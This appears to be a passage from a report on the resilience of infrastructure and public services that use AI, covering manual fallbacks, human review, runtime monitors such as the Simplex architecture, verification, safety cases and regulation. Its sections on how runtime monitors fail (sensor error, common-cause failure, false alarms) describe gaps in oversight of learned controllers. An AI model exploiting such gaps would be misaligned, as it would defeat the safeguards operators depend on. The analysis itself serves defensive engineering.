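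Bainbridge recommended that operators practise, either by running the plant by hand for a short time each shift or by using a simulator. But practising known faults prepares operators only for those faults, so they also need to learn general strategies for unforeseen problems. This training is expensive, and the most reliable systems may require the most of it, because their operators rarely have to take over.

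### Checking in passengers by hand

Late on 19 September 2025, an attack disabled MUSE, a check-in and boarding system that Collins Aerospace supplies to airlines around the world. The European Union's cybersecurity agency said the cause was ransomware, malicious software that usually locks a victim's files until the victim pays (Bloomberg Government, *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights*, 2025). The attack has no known connection with AI, but staff would have had to work without the system in the same way if a faulty AI update had stopped it.

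According to Bloomberg Government's *Europe Air Travel Snarls Continue After Cyberattack* (2025), check-in kiosks and bag-drop machines went offline, and staff processed passengers by hand. Michigan Public's *Cyberattack disrupts check-in systems at major European airports* (2025) reported that the Brussels airport could offer only manual check-in and boarding, while airport operators in Berlin cut their connections to the affected systems.

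The data company Cirium rated delays as low at London Heathrow, moderate at Berlin and significant at Brussels, according to TechNadu's *European Airports Face Disruption, Check-in Systems Issues After Cyberattack*. These ratings don't measure how well each airport's staff worked by hand, because airports also differ in how many of their airlines use MUSE and how many passengers check in online.

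The fallback kept about half the flights at Brussels Airport running on the worst day and about 90% during much of the ten-day disruption. DW reported that the airport cancelled half its flights on Sunday, but the airport's figure of about 140 cancellations out of 276 departures was for Monday, so that may have been the worst day. According to the encyclopedia article *Collins Aerospace cyberattack*, airlines then cancelled about 10% of flights until 29 September, when the airport began introducing a replacement system, also from Collins.

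Those figures are for flights, and public accounts do not include how many passengers an hour staff could check in by hand. The desks may have lost much more than 10% of their capacity, since passengers with a boarding pass on their phone and no bags to check do not need a desk, and airlines can bring in extra staff. An operator testing its fallback should measure the rate of manual work directly, because extra staff and reduced schedules can hide a large drop.

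### Why the queue outlasts the failure

Suppose 100 people an hour arrive at a check-in desk that normally serves 100 an hour. The system fails, and staff working by hand can serve only 40. The queue grows by 60 an hour, and after five hours 300 people are waiting. When the system returns, staff work faster than usual and serve 120 an hour. But 100 new people still arrive every hour, so the queue shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes another 15 hours to clear. In general,

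hours to clear = hours of failure × (*a* − *m*)/(*r* − *a*)

where *a* is the number of people who arrive each hour, *m* is the number staff can serve by hand and *r* is the number they can serve after the repair. If *r* is no greater than *a*, the queue never clears. In this example, people spend a total of 750 hours waiting during the failure and 2,250 hours after it, so three-quarters of the waiting comes after the repair.

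| People served by hand per hour | Waiting after five hours | Hours to clear at 120 an hour | Hours to clear at 150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 8 |
| 40 | 300 | 15 | 6 |
| 60 | 200 | 10 | 4 |

Practising the manual procedure lets staff process more people an hour while the system is down, but spare capacity after the repair matters at least as much. Raising that capacity from 120 to 150 people an hour cuts the recovery from 15 hours to six.

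Cancelling flights early also helps. If the airline cancels half its flights as soon as the system fails, 50 people an hour arrive instead of 100. Only 50 are waiting after five hours, and the queue clears in two and a half hours once the system and the full schedule return. The 250 people on the cancelled flights still need other seats, but they may learn of the cancellation before they leave home. At a real airport, many of the people in the long queue would miss their flights, so the backlog would move to the rebooking desk.

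### When approval is a safeguard

The case for human approval is strongest when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary said something completely different from the assessment, and if she had not read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan. A reviewer can also listen to a claimant's explanation and take responsibility for a decision. Even a reviewer who catches only half of a model's serious errors prevents a great deal of harm, unless they introduce as many of their own.

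Critics reply that an organisation can get most of the savings from automation and leave an employee to take the blame. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who has to approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day can check only 48 properly. If one of the other 252 goes wrong, the organisation can still point out that a person approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An engineer who approves an AI-suggested patch without seeing which systems it affects is in much the same position. A nominal check can also make the service less safe if managers rely on it and skip other precautions.

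Giving reviewers enough time does not necessarily solve the problem. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to supervise an AI that graded students' tests mostly began by regrading the tests themselves. This can catch errors, but it removes the labor saving that justified using the AI. Concentrating on the riskiest cases takes less work, but *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight then depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

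Human approval is a real safeguard when reviewers have independent information, enough time, and a workable alternative if they say no. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should know they may override the system, train on cases where it is wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing the work. When most of these conditions are missing, approval mainly shifts blame to the reviewers, even if it satisfies a legal requirement for human oversight.

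Organisations can test whether their reviewers are catching the system's errors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends random audits, written reasons for the most serious decisions, and checks for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them or who never reject one. A low rejection rate by itself is only weak evidence of poor review. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a batch of 100 recommendations has a 37% chance of containing no errors, so a careful reviewer may have nothing to reject. Adding known errors to the queue is a more direct test. If a reviewer misses 15 of 20, the organisation should assume that most of the model's own errors are getting through too.

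## Engineering methods for containing and testing AI components

Because reviewers miss many of a model's errors, engineers also build protections that don't depend on human attention. Some of these restrict what an AI component can do to the rest of the system. Before the component is deployed, engineers use tests and proofs to find out how it will behave.

### Hard limits and separation

A hard limit is a rule outside the model that blocks or trims any output beyond a set value. Suppose a water utility uses a model to choose the chlorine dose, but the pump's controller accepts only doses between 1 and 2.5 milligrams per litre, and changes of at most 0.1 every ten minutes. If a dirty probe reads too low, the model's chosen dose will keep rising. The actual dose cannot exceed 2.5, and it will take at least 100 minutes to get there from 1.5, which gives staff time to notice.

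Limits do not prevent a wrong output inside the permitted range, such as a dose of 1 when the water needs 2. They can also block the right action in unusual conditions. Even if every device stays within its own limit, the combined change can be too large. If 400 solar farms may each change their output by 5 MW a minute, their total output can change by 2,000 MW a minute, so the grid also needs a limit on the total.

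An AI tool that only gives advice needs no path to the equipment. A utility can guarantee that there is none by using a data diode, which has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so data can leave the plant's network but nothing can come back. A faulty or hijacked model then cannot open a valve, and the plant keeps running if the model goes down. The diode does not help if an engineer reads bad advice and types it in. It also slows work, because staff have to enter approved settings by hand, and managers will be tempted to add a return connection.

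### A simple controller that can take over

Whether an action is safe often depends on the state of the system. Raising the voltage by ten volts is harmless when the voltage is low but dangerous when it is near the limit, so a fixed cap on the size of each action is not enough. Runtime assurance therefore checks every action against current conditions and replaces the AI when necessary.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), realistic learned systems still cannot be fully verified, so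 engineers aim to restrict the learned controller's authority instead of proving it correct.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied this to a small simulated grid. A neural network controlled the voltage from a set of solar panels, and that voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The simple controller was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage in proportion to the load.

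The monitor uses a barrier certificate, a function *h* of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Damare and colleagues proved that if *h* is above zero when the simple controller takes over, it stays above zero. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts what *h* will be after the neural network's next action. It hands control to the simple controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ ≤ 0

Here *x* is the state of the grid, *u* is the proposed action, ĥ is the predicted value and λ is the largest possible error in the prediction. If ĥ is 0.05 and λ is 0.02, the neural network keeps control. If ĥ is 0.01, the simple controller takes over. The monitor also switches if the grid is close to the edge of the range in which the calculation is valid, and it returns control to the neural network once *h* is well above zero again.

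To test the switch, Damare and colleagues used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor triggered the switch at 492.1 volts, 2.3 volts below the limit and about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed it. No human supervisor could act that fast. Switching this late also keeps the better controller in charge for longer. In the simplest setup, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the droop controller.

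The monitor never intervened in 100 ordinary runs of each setup. But when Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would mislead the neural network, they found eight such changes in the simplest setup. All eight pushed the voltage outside its limits without the monitor, and none did with it.

### How the monitor can fail

The safety proof assumes an accurate, noise-free model of the grid. If the voltage sensor in the example above reads 1% low, the true voltage is 497.1 volts when the sensor shows 492.1. That is already over the limit of 494.4, so the monitor switches too late even though it follows its rule exactly.

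A takeover also achieves little if the fallback cannot fix the problem. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a safety shield on a small simulated grid with one line disconnected. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected any that would overload a line. It increased a learned controller's average survival from 50 to 158 of 200 steps, but the most heavily loaded line still reached an average of 114% of its limit. The shield replaced each rejected action with no action, which probably explains the overload, since doing nothing does not relieve a line that is already overloaded.

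A controller with a different design but the same kind of shield lasted all 200 steps and peaked at 85%. On a larger grid, even the plain controller with no shield survived every run, so that test did not show that the shield was needed. The paper is a rough draft and all its results come from simulation, but the small-grid result is a reason not to treat a shield as a guarantee.

An aircraft on the ground has an easier fallback than a grid operator, who has no equivalent of stopping. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a simulated aircraft used a neural network to follow the runway's centreline from camera images, and braked to a stop if a detector flagged the images as too unusual.

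A camera image is also much harder to monitor than a voltage, because there is no simple formula for checking whether the model has interpreted it correctly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range. Another compared the image's brightness and similar properties with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the model.

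The model made errors on 20% of the 2,212 test images. Together, the monitors rejected just under half of those, but they also raised false alarms on 31% of all the images, rejecting them although the model had got them right. The model was still wrong on about 18% of the images that passed all three monitors, so a pilot relying on those would have been hardly better off than with no monitors. Dario and colleagues concluded that the current rate of false alarms is too high for safety-critical use, but they used simple monitors and a strict definition of an error, and better monitors may do well enough.

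Heavy image noise made the model wrong 82% of the time. The monitor that checked brightness and similar image properties rejected every noisy image. The monitor that used the model's internal values caught only about 6% of the errors, because the noise had disturbed those values too. This is a common-cause failure of the model and its monitor. To guard against such failures, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different methods or sensors.

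Even a reliable monitor has drawbacks. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that a Simplex system can let the AI operate only in conditions from which engineers can prove the simple controller will recover. If they can prove recovery only within 1% of the target voltage, the simple controller will take over whenever the voltage strays further, even if deviations of up to 3% would be safe. Filters that continually correct the AI's actions can cause chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth and wear out equipment.

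Runtime assurance suits continuous quantities such as voltage. An AI agent's proposal to delete a cloud database is harder to check this way, because no formula measures how close a deletion is to being unsafe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that examines each such change before it takes effect. The gate can strictly enforce its procedure, but its assessment of whether the change makes sense is only probabilistic, so a flat ban on deletions is more dependable, though cruder.

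### Stopping, undoing and restoring

A software circuit breaker stops using a failing component, switches to the fallback, and after a pause sends a few requests to check whether the component has recovered. Errors, slow responses or an abnormal number of actions can trigger it. Suppose a benefits model normally flags 200 claims a week, and a breaker stops it at 300. If a faulty update would otherwise make it flag 10,000, no more than 300 people are affected before someone investigates. But a breaker with limits based on normal behaviour cannot detect an error that has been there since the first day, so it would not have stopped Robodebt, which was intended to raise a large number of debts.

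Breakers can also cause trouble if many trip together, as the protection at Virginia's data centres did in 2024.

In a staged rollout, the size and length of each stage determine which defects it can reveal. Suppose a supplier sends a new pump-control model to 10 of its 1,000 sites for a week, and the model has a defect that causes a failure at each site about once in 1,000 days. The stage covers 70 site-days, so the chance of seeing a failure is 7%. A second week at 100 sites adds 700 site-days and raises the chance to 54%. If the supplier instead installed the model at all 1,000 sites at once, it would have about one failure a day.

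Longer rollout stages do little to expose a defect that needs a particular trigger. If a model fails in frost, a June rollout will not reveal the defect, however many sites it includes. The update that caused Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had already run for months. A supplier is more likely to find such defects if it chooses early sites that differ in climate, equipment and age, rather than those with the most cooperative staff.

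Rollback means returning to the previous version. To roll back a learned model, the operator must have kept the old model, the code that prepares its data and the settings of any software that reads its output. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may have retired the old version, so the operator needs a contract that keeps it available. Rollback also does not undo what the faulty version has already done. A utility that restores last month's forecasting model in minutes still cannot take back the power it sold because of a bad forecast.

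Backups are useful only if staff can restore data from them. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the live database. The company then discovered that none of its five backup and replication methods was working properly. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

A restoration drill would have exposed this. In a proper drill, staff rebuild the service on empty machines from the backups alone, check that the data are complete and time the process. They should do it without their usual AI tools, since those may be down too. For a forecasting system, the drill could mean planning a day's power from the crude fallback estimate and comparing the result with a plan based on the model's forecast.

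### Shadow operation and stress tests

In shadow operation, the AI receives live data and produces outputs, but the existing system stays in control. Engineers compare the AI's outputs with the existing system's. This is an inexpensive and realistic way to test a demand forecast, because both forecasts can be checked against actual demand a day later.

Shadow operation works less well for a controller, because the controller's actions would have changed what happened next. If the AI would have started a pump at two o'clock and the real operator did not, the tank level at three o'clock differs from the one the AI would have faced. A risk-scoring model has a similar problem, since an agency that pays a claim without investigating it may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

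Stress tests cover conditions that a few months of live data may not include. Engineers can keep the hottest week on record out of a demand model's training data and then test the model on that week, or they can give the model readings with half the weather stations missing. Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they tried their power-flow networks on the congested grid.

Searching for failures automatically can be more effective than choosing conditions by hand. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes such a search for a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. A program generated simulations with random daylight hours, weather and starting positions, and checked whether the aircraft reached the centreline within ten seconds. It easily found cases where the aircraft did not, all within the conditions the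 system was meant to handle.

A later analysis of a taxiing network, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), found that the network sometimes mistook other runway markings for the centreline. One view that led to failure by day was safe at night, because the runway lights helped the network locate the centre. Testing only at night, on the assumption that darkness is always harder, would have missed this failure.

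### Why testing cannot prove high reliability

Suppose a system fails at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

An operator that wants to show fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours therefore needs about 30,000 hours without a failure.

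| Target: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the test time needed to demonstrate a rate of no more than one failure per 10,000 hours rises from 30,000 hours to about 47,000. Even a system that averages one failure per 100,000 hours, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 hours.

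The count applies only to an unchanged system. If the supplier updates the model every month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours, and a month without failures shows only that the failure rate is below one in 243 hours, or about one every ten days. Earlier evidence can reasonably be kept after a small update such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. But retraining can change a model's behaviour everywhere, so keeping the earlier evidence then requires further evidence that it still applies.

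A hundred copies running in parallel can accumulate 30,000 hours of testing in less than two weeks, but if they all run through the same mild weather, the test provides almost no evidence about heatwaves. If a region has ten extremely hot days a year, it would take 30 years to collect the 300 failure-free days needed to show that a daily forecast fails on fewer than 1% of such days.

In 1993, long before modern AI, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, argued that testing could not establish the extremely low failure rates that aircraft software needs. Confidence beyond what testing can support has to come from other sources, such as a design simple enough to analyse or a mathematical proof.

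### Proving what a small neural network will do

A test covers one input at a time. Engineers use formal verification to try to prove that a neural network behaves correctly for every input in a given range, or to find an input for which it does not. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain the main approach, which is to calculate bounds on the network's outputs.

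Suppose two inputs, *a* and *b*, can each be anything from −1 to 1. One neuron calculates *a* + *b* and another calculates *a* − *b*, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The output is the sum of the two results. A simple method that treats them as unrelated gives output bounds of −4 and 4. A method that keeps track of the formulas gives bounds of −2 and 2, because *b* cancels out and leaves 2*a*. If the safe limit is 3, only the second method can prove the network safe. The first method's bounds are too loose to show whether the output can exceed the limit.

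When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. A common kind of neuron, called a ReLU, either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the verifier can examine each possibility separately. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce more than a billion. No known method avoids this growth for every network.

The networks in the main annual competition for verifiers give an idea of the current limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that 13 verifiers tried to solve this year:

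| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Simplified vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| AC optimal power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 pixel values |

Network size is only part of the difficulty. The competition has just 18 problems for its largest network, and some of them change only a single pixel of one image. A proof about one pixel is a very small part of showing that the classifier is safe.

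The power-flow problems involve checking whether a neural network's generator settings could break the limits on lines, voltages or generators, or leave power unbalanced, by more than an acceptable amount. Each proof covers small changes around one pattern of demand with a known good solution, so an operator would need proofs for a far wider range of demand before relying on the neural network in a heatwave.

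Large language models are hard to verify mainly because their correct behaviour is hard to define formally, and less because they have billions of parameters. An engineer who wants to prove that a collision-avoidance network never turns towards a nearby aircraft can write that condition as a formula, but nobody has a formula for whether a switching procedure written in English is correct.

Verifiers can also contain errors. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. *Vancomycert* (2026), which describes a verified drug-dosing system, warns that a bug in the solver could invalidate the proof. Researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to write Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. The use of AI-written verifiers is a good reason to have a second, unrelated verifier check any result that matters.

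### Matching methods to failures

AI can disrupt a service through a wrong output, an outage of the AI itself, a faulty software change or manipulated inputs. Each containment or testing method covers only some of these causes.

| Method | Failures it addresses | Failures it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Extreme outputs, whatever their cause | Plausible wrong outputs |
| One-way separation | Direct commands from a faulty or hijacked AI | Bad advice that staff follow |
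| Runtime assurance | Dangerous actions and sudden loss of the AI controller | False readings that also mislead the monitor |
| Circuit breakers | Outages and sudden changes in behaviour | Errors present from the start |
| Staged rollout and rollback | Faulty updates that show themselves quickly | Latent defects and supplier outages |
| Restoration drills | Long outages and lost data | Wrong outputs that nobody has noticed |
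| Shadow operation and stress tests | Frequent or foreseeable wrong outputs | Rare failures and later changes |
| Formal verification | Wrong outputs within the proven range, including small manipulations | Outages and conditions outside that range |

Emergency patches for flaws that AI has found do not fit this list well, because the operator may not have time for a staged rollout. Fast rollback and practised restoration matter more in that case.

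Cost also affects the choice of method. Crichton and colleagues found large differences in resources between infrastructure operators and called for more help for the poorer ones. A small water utility is unlikely to employ anyone who can construct a barrier certificate, but it can still set limits on its pumps and practise running them by hand, which would probably remove much of its exposure.

### What a safety case contains

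A safety case connects the evidence from these methods to a specific claim. For a utility's demand-forecasting tool, the claim might be that using the tool to schedule power stations will not make shortages more likely than they are now. The case has to state where the claim applies, for example only to day-ahead scheduling and only for temperatures between −15°C and 38°C. It then divides the claim into smaller ones:

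- Large forecast errors are rare in the stated conditions, supported by a year of shadow operation.
- An independent estimate catches most of the remaining errors, supported by tests with deliberately wrong forecasts.
- Staff can schedule power without the tool, supported by the results of the last two drills.
- No new version goes into use without repeating these tests, supported by records of past updates.

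A good case also lists its assumptions and who will check them. If the temperature reaches 40°C, the case no longer applies, and someone has to know that and switch to the fallback.

Few complete safety cases for AI components are public. In 2023 Markus Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They followed a method from the University of York that sets out what evidence to collect at each stage, from the choice of training data to deployment. The case includes a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. The system ran only in a simulator, with a narrow set of road conditions, so even this much work supports a safety claim only for those conditions.

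The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from the official review of a 2006 accident, in which a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

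Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the safety case format encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe, and that they may overlook evidence that it is not. She prefers an analysis that starts by asking how the system could cause harm. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them risk cases. The two positions are closer than they look, because a safety case can require a search for counterevidence, and an outside reviewer can be paid to attack it. However, a well-made safety case can still be wrong, and a long one may persuade readers because of its length.

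### Technical standards

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, which concerns equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a system that shuts down an overheating boiler. Engineers who follow it identify the hazards, decide which safety functions are needed and give each one a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

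Engineers can estimate these rates for hardware from how often parts wear out. Software does not wear out, and the test hours in the earlier table are impractical, so the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels. Engineers have to trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. A neural network does not fit this approach well, because none of its thousands of parameters corresponds to a requirement. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against that use at levels 2 to 4.

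Many engineers keep AI out of the safety function. A learned model may choose a boiler's temperature, while a conventional switch cuts the fuel if the boiler gets too hot. The US nuclear regulator seems to favour a similar division. According to *GURU* (2026), the regulator said in a 2024 assessment that it expects physics-based models to be used in roles that matter for safety.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on AI and functional safety but does not set requirements. It classifies each use by how closely the AI is involved in the safety function, from making decisions within it to having no effect on it. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. The second needs additional measures, such as a monitor or a conventional backup, and no known set of measures is sufficient for the third.

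ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it handles problems. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but it does not show that a particular forecasting model is accurate.

### EASA's approach to learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has some of the most detailed guidance on AI of any safety regulator. EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 AI processes information with no link to decisions, and Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. An adviser like the FAA's SMART would probably be Level 1, although EASA does not regulate it.

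The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the AI. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. That condition matters because people often check AI advice poorly, and EASA says that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers refine the requirements step by step and then test the finished parts against them in reverse order. For machine learning, EASA adds a second V in the middle, making the process W-shaped. Developers first define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training data represent them. They then train the model, check how well it handles new data and small disturbances, and verify that the version installed in the aircraft or ground system behaves like the one they trained.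 The operator then has to monitor the installed model for drift and unexpected behaviour.

The guidance is still growing. In March 2024, EASA published 283 pages of guidance on Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency's proposed specifications of November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. According to *GURU*, SAE International and EUROCAE are still working on a joint industry standard for developing learned components.

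EASA's 2024 guidance assumes that the model is frozen at approval and does not keep learning in use. This assumption suits a small network that estimates an aircraft's position. It is much harder to apply to a language model that a supplier replaces every few months, because the operator may not know what changed and would have to produce much of the evidence again each time.

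## Laws, official guidance and incident reporting

EASA can refuse to approve an AI component in an aircraft, but no regulator has to approve most of the AI in power grids, water plants and benefits offices before staff start using it. The European Union has passed a law whose requirements for some of these systems will apply from December 2027. The United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance and on older rules that apply regardless of what software an operator uses.

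### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, passed in 2024, reserves most of its strict duties for uses it lists as high-risk. According to RTR, Austria's telecommunications regulator, infrastructure AI is on the list if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Air traffic is not on the list, because aviation has its own safety law.

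The Act defines a safety component broadly, as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage on ai-act-law.eu, narrows this to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need to function. It also excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The European Commission gives AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component.

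The category is therefore much smaller than "AI in infrastructure". Members of the European Parliament worked on separating the management of infrastructure from its safety components while the Act was still a proposal, according to Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the result "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. A demand forecast that a grid operator uses every day probably falls outside the category, even though a bad forecast can lead to a shortage.

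A separate entry covers AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, as most fraud models do.

| AI system | High-risk under the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre | Yes | It directly protects people and equipment |
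| Model that watches for dangerous water pressure | Yes, if protection is its purpose | The Act's explanatory text mentions such systems |
| Day-ahead electricity demand forecast | Probably not | The grid uses it to operate, not as a protection |
| Cloudflare's bot detector | Probably not | Its purpose is mainly cybersecurity |
| Model that scores benefit claims for fraud | Probably | It influences who receives or repays a benefit |
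| Model that picks VAT refunds to check | Probably not | The benefits entry does not include taxes |
| Airline crew scheduling based on cost and legal hours | Probably not | Air transport is not in the infrastructure entry |
| Coding tool used by a utility's contractor | No | Writing software is not a listed use |

Robodebt and MiDAS would probably have fallen outside the Act too, because they followed rules that people had written. EU data-protection law would still have restricted the fully automated decisions in both schemes, because it applies whether or not a system counts as AI.

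Suppose a contractor uses an AI coding tool to rewrite a water utility's pump-control program, and the new code fails. The finished program contains no AI, so the high-risk duties don't apply to the program or the tool. The developer of the tool's underlying model has separate duties and, if the model is among the most powerful, must report serious incidents to the Commission. But the developer would probably never learn that its model generated the faulty code.

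### What the Act requires, and when

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system is in use, test it, document how it works and make it record events automatically. The system must be resilient to errors and faults, which may mean adding a backup. The people supervising it must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and should be aware of automation bias. Suppliers of systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

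An operator that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise the system. A public authority that uses AI to decide on benefits must also assess the effects on people's rights before using it, and a claimant can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the AI's output. The rights assessment and the right to an explanation do not apply to the infrastructure category.

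Suppliers and operators were due to comply with these duties by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. McCann FitzGerald advises operators to use the extra time to prepare, since the substance of their obligations has not changed.

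The 16-month delay can have effects that last much longer, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. A private utility that installs a safety component in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

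Once the duties apply, suppliers will have to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include malfunctions that directly or indirectly cause a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which suppliers must report within two days of learning of them. The word "irreversible" could exclude many disruptions. Spain had its power back in 16 hours, so a supplier whose AI caused a similar blackout could argue that the disruption was reversible, though it would still have to report any deaths.

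Other EU laws cover the outage itself. Under the NIS2 Directive, on the security of networks and information systems, important operators must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. These rules cover accidental failures as well as attacks. The final report must give the likely root cause, but the directive does not specifically require operators to say whether AI wrote the code or prompted the change.

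South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses broader categories than EU law. Its list of high-impact AI includes systems used in energy supply, drinking-water production, transport operations and decisions about eligibility for public services, if they could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. A demand-forecasting system is therefore more likely to be covered in South Korea than in the EU. Companies must manage risks, provide human supervision and keep records. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

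### What binds operators in the United States

| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology | Any infrastructure operator | No |
| NIST's risk framework and planned infrastructure profile | Any organisation | No |
| NERC's reliability standards | Companies that own or run the main grid | Yes |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Yes, but only to assess risks and plan for emergencies |
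| White House rules on high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Yes, with waivers |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Operators in Montana whose critical facilities AI controls | Yes, but only to have a risk policy |

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the particular plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It advises operators to ask suppliers which products contain AI and to include AI failures in their emergency plans. A utility that ignores the guidance breaks no law, but a court might consider it when deciding whether the utility had been careless.

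The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary, general framework for managing AI risks and is working on a version, called a profile, for critical infrastructure. The profile could address a problem raised at CSET's 2024 workshop, where participants said organisations were often unsure how to combine NIST's AI and cybersecurity frameworks. One participant described responsibility for AI risk as a "hot potato" among senior executives.

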